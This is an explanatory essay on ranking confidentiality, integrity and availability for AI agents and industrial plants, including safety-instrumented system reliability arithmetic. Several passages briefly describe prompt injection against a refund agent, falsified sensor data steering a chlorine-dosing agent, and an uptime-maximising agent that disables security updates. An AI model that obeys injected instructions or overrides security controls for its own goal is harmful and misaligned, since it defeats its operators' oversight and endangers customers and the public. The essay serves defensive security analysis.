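# Which Security Property Should Come First When AI Agents Act: Confidentiality, Integrity or Availability

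## The three security properties and what changes when software acts

Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the three properties that computer security traditionally aims to protect. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read information. Integrity means that nobody has changed data, commands or programs without authority. Availability means that a system, or some function of it, works when someone needs it. Specialists call them the CIA triad, after their initials.

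They often also rank the properties. In the usual ranking, offices put confidentiality first, while factories and power stations put availability first and confidentiality last. AI agents make it harder to say which ranking to use. An AI agent is software in which an AI model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through tools or machines, often with no person approving each step. Some agents adjust industrial equipment, and others spend money or change records. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide which property to protect first, and availability is not obviously the right choice, because an agent can do damage by running.

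Safety is separate from security. It means freedom from unacceptable physical harm to people, equipment or the environment. A boiler controller can have all three security properties and still be unsafe. If its designers chose the wrong pressure limit, the boiler may explode even though the controller works every day, leaks no data and runs exactly the program they wrote.

### A checklist with no order in it

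The triad began as a list of things to remember, and *The Evolution of Information Security Goals from the 1960s to Today* (Cherdantseva and Hilton, 2012) traces its history. In the 1950s and 1960s computers were rare and expensive, and their owners worried mostly about reliability and physical access. During the 1970s concern moved to the information itself. By 1975 specialists were sorting threats into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use, which violate confidentiality, integrity and availability respectively.

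The familiar wording came about a decade later. Cherdantseva and Hilton credit it to Leo, Owens and Tipton, who worked on it at NASA's Johnson Space Center in 1986 and 1987. They wanted terms that business and engineering managers would easily understand, and did not intend a precise or complete definition of security. Nothing in this history suggests that they ordered the words by importance.

The habit of putting secrecy first comes largely from the military agencies that sponsored the research before the early 1980s and cared most about classified documents. Priorities changed once companies took an interest. In 1987 the researchers Clark and Wilson identified unauthorised modification as the most dangerous threat to a commercial firm, which made integrity a higher priority. The Morris worm, a self-spreading program that disrupted the early Internet in 1988, did the same for availability.

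The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), an American attempt to set out general principles of computer security, states that the weight of each property "depends strongly on circumstances". Its best example is a typesetting system. The same machine needs confidentiality when a company prints proprietary material, integrity when a government prints laws, and availability when a newspaper prints tomorrow's edition.

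In another of the council's examples, a telephone exchange, availability depends on integrity. An exchange can lose an occasional call or billing record without lasting damage, so the integrity of single transactions matters little. But the integrity of its control programs is critical, because corrupting them stops the exchange from switching calls, which is its purpose. Ranking either property above the other therefore misdescribes how the exchange works.

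Lawmakers have not settled on an order either. The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* lists integrity first, then confidentiality, then availability. The European Union (2022), in its NIS2 Directive on network security, lists availability first, then authenticity, integrity and confidentiality. Neither definition includes a rule about which property to give up when the properties cannot all hold.

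### Control loops

Operational technology, or OT, consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. It includes industrial control systems, but also the systems that run trains, lifts and the heating in large buildings. Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023), in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe the basic unit of this technology as a control loop with three kinds of device:

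1. A sensor measures some physical property, such as temperature or pressure, and sends the measurement to the controller.
2. The controller uses the measurement and a target value, the set point, to work out a command.
3. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, carries out the command and so changes the process.

Then the sensor measures again. A thermostat is a small control loop. In a large plant the loops nest, so the set point of one depends on a value from another. A cycle takes anything from milliseconds to minutes.

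Errors in a control loop turn into physical events without anyone having to read a screen. Stouffer and colleagues list six kinds of incident an OT system may face, including unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds, false information sent to operators, blocked or delayed data, and interference with safety systems. None of the six is a leak, although the handbook elsewhere lists the compromise of proprietary information as a risk.

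### Agents and the agent pipeline

An agent has a loop of its own. The Australian Signals Directorate, in guidance written jointly with cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes the usual design: a large language model (a model trained on text, which produces text) together with external tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. For security purposes the permissions and controls around the model matter as much as the model, so it helps to treat the whole chain as one object, the agent pipeline. Its parts, in order, are:

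1. inputs, meaning everything the agent takes in, from sensor readings to e-mails and the replies of other programs;
2. memory, which holds material from earlier steps and earlier tasks;
3. planning, in which the model works out the next step towards its goal;
4. permission checks, which compare the proposed step with what the agent may do;
5. actions, the calls to tools or machines that change something outside the agent;
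6. the stop control, with which a person or another program can halt the agent;
7. logs, the record of what the agent took in and did.

The result of each action becomes a new input. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, stresses this loop because it lets a single corruption spread. In one example, a malicious document from outside distorts the model's reasoning, persists in memory and eventually triggers an unauthorised action.

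An AI agent closely resembles a control loop, with inputs as the sensor, planning as the controller, and actions as the actuator. But a conventional controller applies a fixed algorithm to numbers, whereas an agent built on a language model takes in text, which can contain instructions. This allows prompt injection, where someone places text in an agent's inputs that the agent wrongly treats as instructions.

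Baek and colleagues point out that many failures of a plain chatbot end at the generated text unless a person or another program acts on it. An agent acts on its own output, so the same error can become a payment or a pump command. Integrity therefore covers more for agents. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as protecting control flows as well as data, and Baek and colleagues distinguish the integrity of the agent's goal, of its memory and observations, and of its authorised actions. Availability also covers more. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, counts endless loops and excessive use of computing resources as availability failures, along with crashes.

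Some harmful actions involve no attacker. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a notice from January 2026, lists as a risk models that harm security without any hostile input, for instance by satisfying the letter of a goal and defeating its purpose. Even then, the data, commands and programs may all be as their owners left them. Integrity here means freedom from tampering, so such a case is not an integrity failure, although some writers would call it one because they use the word for correctness in general. The narrow sense is more useful because tampering and error need different defences. An agent can also hurt someone with a command it was authorised to issue.

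### A dosing agent and a refund agent

Two invented examples, one physical and one financial, will run through everything that follows.

The first works at a town's waterworks, where it adjusts the chlorine that kills germs in drinking water. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* describes a similar commercial system at a municipal plant. It sets the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together for removal, within limits that the operators manage. The company reports a 13% cut in chemical use. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* lists chemical dosing, pumping and aeration among the most promising uses for such systems. In *From chatbots to agents*, the Dutch water research institute KWR says it expects agents to become more important across the sector and wants clear human oversight of them.

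The hypothetical dosing agent receives the water flow, the temperature and a meter reading of the chlorine left after treatment. Every few minutes it chooses a new set point for the dosing pump, and an ordinary controller runs the pump to match. Operators set upper and lower limits on the dose.

If a water treatment plant's data leaks, outsiders learn flow rates and chlorine levels, which are mostly of little interest. A leak of passwords or network diagrams would be worse, mainly because it would help someone tamper with the plant later.

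The danger to people comes from tampering. Suppose the agent aims for 1 milligram of chlorine per litre and an attacker makes the meter report double the true value. The agent lowers the dose until the meter shows 1, but the water then contains only 0.5. In general, if the meter reports *k* times the true value, the water settles at the target divided by *k*, unless the dose first hits one of the operators' limits. Too little chlorine lets germs survive, and too much can irritate people and form harmful by-products. The agent itself has not malfunctioned. *Physical AI* (2026) describes this pattern, in which a perception model works correctly on falsified measurements, and the reverse, in which someone alters a planner's valid command before it reaches the controller.

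The effect of a failure depends on which function fails. If only the agent fails, the pump can hold its last set point while an operator takes over, and residents notice nothing for a while. If the pump fails, untreated water starts moving towards people's taps. If the plant shuts its outlet to prevent that, the town relies on stored water until the tanks run dry. A statement about "availability" is nearly meaningless unless it specifies one of these three functions. Whether the plant has a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing unacceptable harm, also depends on the function.

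The second example is a refund agent for an online shop. It reads the customer's message, the order record and the shop's refund policy. It approves claims of up to £200 through the payment system and passes larger ones to a member of staff.

A leak exposes names, addresses and purchases, and the shop cannot make that information private again. Altered inputs or commands cost the shop money. For example, a fraudster edits an order record or hides instructions in a complaint, and the agent pays a claim it should have refused. It might also refuse honest customers. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners includes a similar scenario, in which an attacker compromises a scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent. The support agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions, and the attacker moves on to nearby agents that handle billing and refunds.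 If the refund agent stops, customers wait and staff work through the queue by hand. The delay is annoying and may be expensive in the week after Christmas, but the shop can usually repair the damage.

### Harm, likelihood and conflict

Arguments about which property comes first tend to run three questions together.

One question is which loss does the most harm. This question underlies FIPS 199, a US federal standard that NIST (2004) describes as defining the maximum impact a breach of each property could have on an organisation or individuals. For the dosing agent, altered data or commands look worst. The answer is less clear for the refund agent, because a leak of every customer's records could easily cost more than a series of fraudulent £200 payments.

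The most harmful loss may not be the most likely one. The dosing agent will probably suffer dropped connections and software crashes far more often than sabotage. The refund agent faces constant attempts at manipulation, because anyone who has a grievance or wants free money can write to it. Since likelihood and harm can differ, the European Union's directive defines risk as a combination of the two, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose the dosing agent crashes once a month, at £500 a time in overtime, while successful tampering happens once in 200 years and costs £20 million. Crashes are then 2,400 times as frequent, but they cost £6,000 a year on average, against £100,000 for tampering. These figures are invented, and real estimates for rare attacks are often little better than guesses, but they show how a plant could experience only outages for decades and still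 face a greater risk from altered data.

Neither answer settles which property should take priority when two conflict. Suppose the chlorine meter jumps to an implausible value at three in the morning. The plant can keep dosing on a reading that may be false, or it can stop and wait for someone to check. Tampering may be the worse loss overall, but stopping at every odd reading would cause many interruptions for each attack caught, and water without chlorine is also dangerous. The refund agent's conflicts are less obvious. For example, detailed logs help investigators find out who altered what, but they also create a second copy of the customers' data that could leak.

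Sometimes a badly chosen goal decides the conflict before anyone has thought about it, as when an agent puts availability first because its job is to maximise a system's uptime. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, such an agent might disable security updates because they require a restart.

"Availability first" can mean that outages do the most damage, that they happen most often, or that a system should keep running even when this conflicts with confidentiality or integrity. Damage estimates provide evidence about the first claim, and incident records about the second. The third is a design decision for a particular function. The following sections address these meanings separately.

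## How industrial control came to put availability first

The availability-first ordering, often written AIC, ranks availability above integrity and integrity above confidentiality. It took hold when plants that had run for decades on isolated equipment began to use office networks, operating systems and security tools. Reversing the initials CIA (confidentiality, integrity, availability) gave engineers a quick way to tell newcomers that a plant's security priorities differ from an office's.

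### From isolated plants to office networks

Stouffer and colleagues explain that early control systems had little in common with office computers. They stood alone and used specialised hardware and proprietary protocols, which are a manufacturer's own rules for exchanging messages. Tampering with one usually required getting into the building, and engineers worried much more about the process stopping than about tampering. *Rethinking the CIA Triad in Operational Technology Environments* (2026), an article from the security consultancy IOActive, gives examples of what an unexpected outage can cause, such as a blast furnace that nobody can shut down safely, a production run wasted halfway through, or a water plant that loses pressure.

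The isolation ended because standard computers were cheaper than custom ones and companies wanted production figures to reach head office without anyone retyping them. ISASecure, a certification scheme for industrial products, describes a two-decade migration from vendors' own technology to Microsoft Windows and TCP/IP, the protocols the Internet runs on. In *Industrial information system security Part 1*, Naedele and Dzung (2005) warned plant engineers that many commercial platforms in modern automation systems were known to be vulnerable.

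Most of the people who knew how to deal with such weaknesses worked in office IT (information technology). They brought accounts that lock after a few wrong passwords, regular patches, virus scanners, and programs that probe every device on a network. These tools make sense in an office, but in a plant any of them can interrupt a process.

### Why an office security tool can stop a plant

One reason is timing. If a controller reads the pressure in a vessel ten times a second and a virus scan occupies its processor for half a second, the controller misses five readings and the valve stays where it was. An office worker would barely notice such a delay. Cosman and Gilsinn (2013) warn in *ISA99 Response to Request for Information* that delays introduced by IT security products can disturb control in unexpected ways.

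Restarting a computer is also harder to arrange in a plant. The US Department of War's *DoW Control Systems/Operational Technology Security Requirements Guide* (2026) notes that plants must often plan outages days or weeks ahead and need to test new software exhaustively before installing it. A refinery can't restart its controllers each time Microsoft releases a monthly patch, so a weakness may stay open until the next maintenance shutdown.

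The age of the equipment makes this worse. Stouffer and colleagues say an OT component typically lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office IT, and Cosman and Gilsinn say devices in the field last decades. In 2013 many industrial protocols still had no security mechanisms. An old controller may hang when a network scanner sends it an unfamiliar message, because its designers assumed that only other plant equipment would contact it.

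The Department of War's guide describes how a security patch at a NASA research facility stopped the equipment that monitored a large engineering oven. A fire then destroyed the spacecraft hardware inside. The reboot for the patch had also interfered with the alarm, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours.

This accident, which people cite as a reason to put availability first, supports doing so only for certain functions. NASA lost the monitoring and the alarm, but the oven evidently kept heating. NASA would have been much better off if the oven had stopped too.

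Confidentiality came last mainly because control systems hold little that needs hiding. They rarely store personal information, according to Cosman and Gilsinn, and their networks often have no e-mail and no direct connection to the Internet. Plants do have some secrets, such as product recipes, and industrial security standards aim to prevent the loss of proprietary information, but that loss seemed less urgent than a stopped turbine.

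### The ISA99 documents and the training slides

The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional association, gave the job of writing those standards to a committee called ISA99. In 2013 its co-chairs, Cosman and Gilsinn, counted 569 members from well over 150 companies and organisations. ISA approved the first part, *Security for Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, on 29 October 2007. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for worldwide use, based its own version, *Industrial communication networks* (2009), on that part. The series is now called ISA/IEC 62443. Part 1-1 covers concepts, and Part 2-1, which ISA first published under an older number in 2009, covers managing a security programme.

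The first part (ISA, 2007) defines security broadly, to cover unintentional as well as intentional interference with a plant's proper operation. By that definition, the NASA patch caused a security failure even though there was no attack.

The availability-first ordering appears in the same part, in a clause on security objectives that includes a figure comparing industrial systems with general IT systems. The clause ranks confidentiality first for a typical business system and availability first for an industrial one, with integrity second in both. It describes this as the general pattern, though integrity may come first in some circumstances. Oil IT Journal's *ISA 99*, a trade report on the committee's new documents, described industrial security more simply, as "primarily concerned with maintaining the availability of all system components".

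The ranking lost its exceptions as it spread through presentations. Tofino Security's *SCADA Security Basics* is a blog post from about 2012 by Eric Byres, an engineer at a company that sold industrial firewalls. (SCADA is a kind of control system for equipment spread over a wide area.) The post reproduces a table that a colleague had published a week earlier in a summary of a talk. The table lists confidentiality, integrity and availability in that order for IT and in reverse for industrial systems, with no exceptions.

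IOActive reports that most introductory talks on the subject still tell newcomers to forget CIA and think AIC. It says the slogan was meant to correct people who arrived with office habits, and did harm only when they began to treat it as a design principle. A reader commenting on Byres's post similarly said the ordering was meant to show that control systems are different and can't go down without possible danger to people and equipment. The reader thought that taking it any further would just confuse everyone.

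*The Differences Between ICS/OT and IT Security* (2025), a poster from the large security training company SANS, makes this point without using the initials for confidentiality, integrity and availability. It begins by contrasting the protection of data with the protection of physical processes and human safety.

### What the standards actually rank

Byres attributed the ranked table to Part 2-1 of 62443, while IOActive says that neither 62443 nor the NIST handbook by Stouffer and colleagues endorses any ranking, and each claim is partly right.

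Byres served in the working group that prepared the first part of the 62443 series. The comparison of objectives is in Part 1-1, and Trend Micro, a security company, reads the management system in Part 2-1 as treating availability as especially important. So 62443 does contain an availability-first ordering, as a description of what industrial operators usually want.

IOActive has a better case on the parts that set out what a plant must build. IEC (2013), the part on system requirements, sorts them into numbered groups. Integrity is group 3, confidentiality is group 4 and availability is group 7. If the numbers were a ranking, availability would come last. How strictly a plant applies each group depends on its risk assessment.

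The committee's own summaries order the properties differently, which suggests that the ranking was not a rule. ISA (2017) gives the goal of the series as improving "safety, availability, integrity and confidentiality". Cosman and Gilsinn describe the difference between offices and plants as CIA versus IAC, with integrity first, in the same paragraph in which they name availability as a goal of industrial security.

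Stouffer and colleagues do rank the properties, summarizing OT security as typically putting integrity and availability before confidentiality, with safety as an overarching priority. Their table of differences between IT and OT puts human safety first and protection of the process second. IOActive therefore overstates its case, since this is a priority order with confidentiality at the bottom. However, the order does not place availability above integrity. Protecting a process can also mean stopping it, as when a pump loses its cooling and someone has to switch it off.

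The Department of War's guide is easy to misread. It numbers five mission objectives:

1. maintain system availability;
2. maintain system integrity;
3. maintain human safety;
4. maintain environmental safety;
5. maintain physical security.

The numbers are only labels for the objectives. If they were a ranking, uptime would come ahead of human lives. The guide rates each security activity separately against each objective. Managing users' credentials, for example, has high priority for integrity, moderate priority for availability and low priority for environmental safety. The guide lets the people responsible for each system decide which objectives are most relevant to them.

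Elsewhere the guide does call availability "often the primary security objective", because many industrial processes are continuous and can't tolerate unexpected outages. It also uses "integrity" more broadly than freedom from tampering, to mean that a system executes the correct instructions on the correct data at the correct time.

These documents give solid support for putting confidentiality last in most plants, but much weaker support for putting availability above integrity. None of them tells an operator to keep running on data that may be false.

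### The rule about essential functions

The strictest priority in 62443 applies to essential functions. In the definition that Cosman and Gilsinn quote, these are the functions a plant needs to maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment under control. Security measures must not harm them unless a risk assessment supports doing so. BIS's *Industrial Communication Networks* (2013), the Indian standards bureau's synopsis of the part on system requirements, extends this protection to emergency procedures and adds that office security measures, as often deployed, can disable those procedures.

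Offices commonly lock an account after five wrong passwords, and a worker who is locked out can call the help desk. But if pressure is rising in a reactor and a hurried operator mistypes the password five times, the lockout prevents the operator from opening the relief valve. An attacker who can't guess the password could also cause the lockout on purpose by entering wrong guesses. Cosman and Gilsinn therefore give, as one example of the rule, that accounts used for essential functions must never lock, even temporarily.

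In the other examples, essential functions must also continue if the server that vouches for digital identities fails, and identity checks must not prevent a safety system from starting. If a firewall cuts off part of the plant during an attack, the essential functions in that part must keep working. An attacker who floods the network with traffic must not be able to stop the safety system from acting.

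All this weakens security, because a login that never locks also helps intruders. Cosman and Gilsinn suggest compensating with measures outside the control system, such as physical barriers, background checks on staff, and round-the-clock supervision.

When security and operation conflict, the rule protects the ability to stop as well as the ability to run, because shutting down safely is itself an essential function. This makes it narrower than a strict availability-first rule. Cosman and Gilsinn even accept that some plants may allow a security measure to halt continuous production, provided that the protection of people and the environment stays in place.

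At the waterworks with the chlorine-dosing agent, the rule would cover the pump, the chlorine alarm and the operators' ability to override the dose. It would probably not cover the agent, since the plant can run without it for a while.

### Byres's oversized pizzas

Byres reproduced the ranked table to disagree with it. Within hours of the table's first appearance, two readers had offered exceptions, arguing that integrity matters more than availability in safety systems and network management systems. Byres went further and argued that integrity nearly always matters more, even where nobody can get hurt.

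In the post, Byres asks readers to imagine a line that makes 10-inch frozen pizzas and puts them in boxes. The control system sends a wrong message, and the line starts making 15-inch pizzas, which don't fit. He expects any production manager to stop the line and fix the fault.

This is integrity in the wide sense of correctness, since a software bug could send the wrong message as easily as an attacker could. Byres makes a good argument against running a line for its own sake, but the example is a frozen pizza line, which can stop for an afternoon without hurting anyone. The engineer in charge of a hospital's electricity supply would have to think harder before shutting it down.

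Byres also points to the error check in messages between control devices. The sender calculates a short number from the contents of each message and attaches it as the last two or four bytes. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. If too many messages fail the check, the system goes down. Vendors don't let customers turn the check off. Byres concludes that engineers long ago judged bad information to be worse than none, because a customer will be angrier about a controller that opens the wrong valve than about one that opens no valve.

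One commenter objected that engineers designed these checks for unreliable wiring, not for attackers. The objection is correct and limits the argument, because the calculation involves no secret and anyone who alters a message can also work out the matching number. The commenter also argued that losses of integrity are less likely than losses of availability, and that plants should concentrate on the more likely problem. Byres was comparing how bad the outcomes are, so the two positions are compatible.

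Another commenter described an operator in danger who needs to get a command to a safety system. Everyone would want that command to have a chance of working, even if part of it arrived corrupted. This is probably the best counterexample in the discussion, although whether it holds depends on the command. Designers can build a stop button so that almost any signal, or even the loss of the signal, means stop, but a corrupted instruction to open valve 14 might open valve 15 instead.

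Someone who otherwise agreed with Byres made an exception for fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers carry the pilot's movements to the control surfaces electronically. A few corrupted readings do little harm, because the control loop treats them as noise and soon receives good ones. A brief gap in readings is tolerable too, but a long one is not, since the aircraft can't stop while someone investigates. The comparison with noise works for random errors, but not for an attacker who pushes every reading in the same direction, as in the earlier example of the chlorine meter that shows double the true value.

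One commenter had heard from electric utilities that they usually worry more about false commands sent to equipment than about false readings sent back. A false command changes the process immediately, while an operator who sees an odd reading can compare it with others or send a colleague to look at the sensor. This defence depends on someone having the time and inclination to doubt the screen. Nobody checks the dosing agent's meter before each change of dose, so a false reading can harm the water almost as directly as a false command.

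Dale Peterson, a specialist in control-system security, thought it hardly mattered whether availability or integrity came first. Peterson wrote that plant owners had done a great job on availability, but that most industrial control systems had no integrity, and that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges while they seemed to run normally, had shown the consequences. The question then becomes where to spend the next pound of the security budget. Even the most important property may need little extra money if engineers have already spent fifty years protecting it.

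Several readers doubted that one ranking of the three properties could fit a whole plant. One would put integrity first for a safety controller, availability first for heating and ventilation, and confidentiality above availability for a system that holds a company's key designs.

### An older argument for integrity

Computer scientists had questioned the priority of secrecy long before Byres. In 1977 Kenneth Biba of MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, published a model of integrity that reverses the rules of the best-known military model of secrecy. The secrecy model, by Bell and LaPadula, stops people from reading documents above their clearance and from copying secrets into less secret files. Biba's model instead ranks programs and data by trustworthiness. Under its strict version, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more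 trustworthy than itself, so doubtful information never flows into trusted records. This policy is so demanding that the online shop's refund agent could not read a customer's complaint and then issue a payment. Biba was also writing for the military, and he showed that integrity needs its own rules but did not claim that it should outrank secrecy.

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson argued that companies have more to fear from altered data than from leaks, and they proposed a model borrowed from bookkeeping. Users may change important data only through approved programs that keep the records consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping requires a matching credit for every debit. The model also divides duties, so that the clerk who orders goods can't approve the payment for them. Because Clark and Wilson were comparing integrity with confidentiality, they did not settle whether a company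 should close its ledger when it suspects a false entry, the kind of choice Byres and the commenters disagreed about.

### Safety as a fourth property

In *Control system cybersecurity is CIAS not CIA (or IAC)*, the control-systems engineer Joe Weiss proposes adding an S for safety. He accepts that plants reverse the office ordering but thinks the reversal still leaves out safety, arguably the most important thing. He counts more than 50 control-system cyber incidents that injured or killed people, and complains of a gap between safety and security specialists. The post doesn't list the incidents or separate attacks from accidents, so the figure is evidence that control-system failures can kill, but weak evidence of how often attackers are responsible.

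IOActive also considers safety the missing property. It objects that under AIC, safety and availability count as the same concern, as if a plant were safe whenever it is running. When a compromised system endangers people, the right response is to shut it down and accept the lost production, and IOActive notes that operators in the nuclear, chemical and oil industries do this routinely.

Adding safety to the list would remind a security team what it is protecting but would not tell the team what to do. Availability, integrity and confidentiality are properties of a computer system, whereas safety is a result people want from it, and achieving that result can require opposite actions. Stopping an overheating reactor is usually safest, but the pump that disinfects a town's water may need to keep running while someone checks the meter. An operator told only to put safety first still has to work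 out which situation applies, sometimes within seconds, so many plants leave the decision to separate, dedicated equipment.

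## How safety-instrumented systems decide when to stop a plant

A safety-instrumented system (SIS) consists of sensors, logic, and valves or switches that bring a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Stouffer and colleagues describe it as typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear processes. Engineers weigh lost production against danger in advance, perhaps by years, so that nobody has to do it while the pressure is rising. The engineers choose the limit, the number of sensors, and how many sensors must agree before the plant stops. The arithmetic behind those choices is fairly simple, and "availability first" can justify opposite designs.

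### From pressure sensor to shutoff valve

Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, uses the example of a pipeline that can take 139 bar upstream but only 48 bar downstream. An ordinary controller keeps the downstream pressure low by adjusting a control valve. If that valve sticks open, the full pressure reaches the weaker pipe. Protecting the pipe against this one hazard is a safety-instrumented function, and one SIS may perform many such functions. With a single device of each kind, it works like this:

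1. A pressure sensor on the weaker pipe sends its reading to the logic solver, a small dedicated computer or a set of relays.
2. The logic solver compares the reading with the trip point, here 48 bar.
3. Below the trip point, the logic solver keeps a current flowing to a small pilot valve. The pilot valve supplies compressed air, which holds the big shutoff valve open against a spring.
4. When the reading reaches the trip point, the logic solver cuts the current. The air escapes and the spring closes the shutoff valve.
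5. The shutoff valve stays closed until someone resets the system, even if the pressure falls again.

This design is known as de-energise-to-trip. A severed cable, a power cut or a leaking air line closes the valve just as a real overpressure would, so none of these faults can remove the protection without being noticed. The drawback is that a blown fuse can halt production. A fire pump can't work this way, because it needs power to run. For such equipment, IEC's *Functional Safety* (2003), the first edition of IEC 61511, requires backup power and a means of detecting a broken circuit. It also normally requires a manual stop, such as a push button, that works without the logic solver.

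The valve has to close within the process safety time, which is the period available before the accident happens, but specialists disagree about when that period starts. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* uses the definition from the standard IEC 61508, which counts from the original failure in the process or its controller. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, counts from when the process reaches the trip point, because the time of the original failure may be unknown.

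Suppose the control valve sticks open at 40 bar, the pressure rises by half a bar per second, and the weaker pipe bursts at 60 bar. The pipe bursts 40 seconds after the failure and 24 seconds after the pressure passes 48 bar, when the safety function starts to respond. A common rule of thumb limits the safety function's response time to half the process safety time. If the process safety time is counted from 48 bar, the limit is 12 seconds, and a shutoff valve that takes that long closes 12 seconds before the pipe would burst. Counting from the failure raises the limit to 20 seconds and leaves a margin of four.

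Dearden considers the 50% rule somewhat arbitrary. The margin exists because valves close more slowly as they foul and wear. Halving the time allows for a valve whose closing time increases by 10% of the original every year for ten years. That may be reasonable for a valve in a dirty pipe but is far too generous for an electrical switch, for which Dearden suggests 0.5% a year.

A shutoff valve may also stand open for years, and if its stem has seized, nobody will know until it needs to close. Plants therefore run proof tests at fixed intervals, in which technicians simulate high pressure and check that the whole safety function responds. Self-checking electronics catch some faults sooner, such as a lost sensor signal. Dangerous faults that stay hidden until the next proof test matter most for the calculations below.

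The SIS must also be separate from the ordinary controller, because a controller failure is one of the most likely reasons the SIS would be needed. Suppose the two share a pressure sensor that sticks at 30 bar. The controller opens the control valve to raise a pressure that seems low, and the SIS does nothing because it receives the same reading. IEC requires enough independence to prevent the controller from compromising the SIS. If the failure of a shared device would both upset the process and disable the protection, IEC allows the sharing only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

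Stouffer and colleagues explain that safety systems traditionally had no connection to the rest of the control system. Some modern ones are connected, which lets them send information to the controller. A connection may also give intruders a way in, and the attackers behind the Triton malware reached a safety system in 2017.

The IEC standard limits how much a plant may rely on an ordinary controller for safety. Unless the controller itself meets the standard, the plant must assume that the controller fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and may claim only that it reduces a risk by a factor of less than ten.

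### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety equipment in all industries. IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants, where engineers assemble approved devices into a safety-instrumented system (SIS). The current edition of IEC 61511-1, the first part of that standard, dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017 (IEC, 2026).

Both standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. For a function that rarely has to act, the level sets a target for the average probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion when the function has to act. A SIL 1 function fails on one in 10 to one in 100 demands, and a SIL 2 function on one in 100 to one in 1,000. Each further level is ten times stricter. If the pipeline's controller fails dangerously once in 11 years and the safety function fails on one in 100 demands, the pipe bursts about once in 1,100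 years.

"Integrity" has a different meaning here than in security. The IEC defines safety integrity as the average probability that the safety-instrumented system performs its functions satisfactorily under the stated conditions and within a stated period. This definition covers the reliability of the protection but not its resistance to tampering. A safety function could meet the numerical target for safety integrity level (SIL) 3 and still accept a new trip point from anyone who plugs in a laptop. In terms of the CIA triad, a SIL mostly measures the availability of the protection.

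IEC divides the failures that affect safety integrity into random hardware failures, such as a worn-out component, and systematic failures, such as a software bug or a wrong trip point in the specification. Random failures occur at fairly predictable rates across a large stock of similar parts. A systematic failure recurs whenever its cause does, and replacing the broken part usually doesn't help. IEC states that nobody can quantify systematic failures statistically, so the standard sets rules for design, review and testing that are meant to prevent them.

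### Voting between sensors

Ye's pipeline has three pressure sensors, and the flow stops when any two report 48 bar. Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting. In a one-out-of-two scheme, either of two sensors can stop the plant, and in a two-out-of-two scheme, both must signal a stop.

Let L be the rate at which a sensor develops dangerous hidden faults, and T the time between proof tests. For a single sensor, the probability of a hidden fault rises steadily from zero just after a test to about LT just before the next, so the average is about LT/2.

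A one-out-of-two scheme fails only if both sensors are dead. The probability of this at time t after a test is about (Lt)², which averages to (LT)²/3 over the test interval. Multiplying the two single-sensor averages would give (LT)²/4, which is too low because the two sensors are each most likely to be dead at the same time, just before the next test. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, shows that testing the sensors half an interval apart cuts the average probability of failure by 38%.

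In a two-out-of-two scheme, one dead sensor disables the protection. Either sensor can be dead, so the probability of losing protection is LT, twice that of a single sensor. A two-out-of-three scheme fails if any two of its three sensors are dead. Three pairs are possible, each with probability (LT)²/3, for a total of (LT)².

These formulas assume that the sensors fail independently, but a technician may calibrate all of them wrongly, or the same dirt may block them all. The usual correction attributes a fraction b, called the beta factor, of each sensor's failures to causes that disable every sensor at once. These shared failures act like one extra sensor with failure rate bL, which adds about bLT/2. A two-out-of-two scheme doesn't need this term, because a single failure already defeats it.

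*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on reliability by Lundteigen and Rausand, derives the same four formulas and the same correction. Ye's general formula also reproduces them. Strictly, the independent part should be multiplied by (1 − b)², which reduces it by about 10% when b is 5%. The formulas hold only when LT is small and demands occur less than about once a year.

Needless shutdowns, or spurious trips, have their own formulas. Let S be the rate at which one sensor fails in the safe direction, by reporting a high pressure that isn't there, and R the time needed to repair it. A single sensor causes trips at rate S, and one-out-of-two voting doubles this to 2S. With two-out-of-two or two-out-of-three voting, a trip requires either a false alarm from a second sensor during the repair time R or one cause that affects several sensors.

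Suppose L = 2 per million hours, T = 8,760 hours (one year), b = 5%, S = 5 per million hours and R = 24 hours. At these values of L and T, a sensor passes about 56 annual tests for each one it fails, according to Lundteigen and Rausand. A site with 25 such sensors can still expect to find a failed one roughly every two years.

| Voting scheme | Probability of failure on demand | In the example | Hours per year without protection | Spurious-trip rate | In the example |
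|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | LT/2 | 0.0088 | 77 | S | one in 23 years |
| One-out-of-two | (LT)²/3 + bLT/2 | 0.00054 | 5 | 2S | one in 11 years |
| Two-out-of-two | LT | 0.0175 | 153 | 2S²R + bS | one in 454 years |
| Two-out-of-three | (LT)² + bLT/2 | 0.00074 | 7 | 6S²R + bS | one in 450 years |

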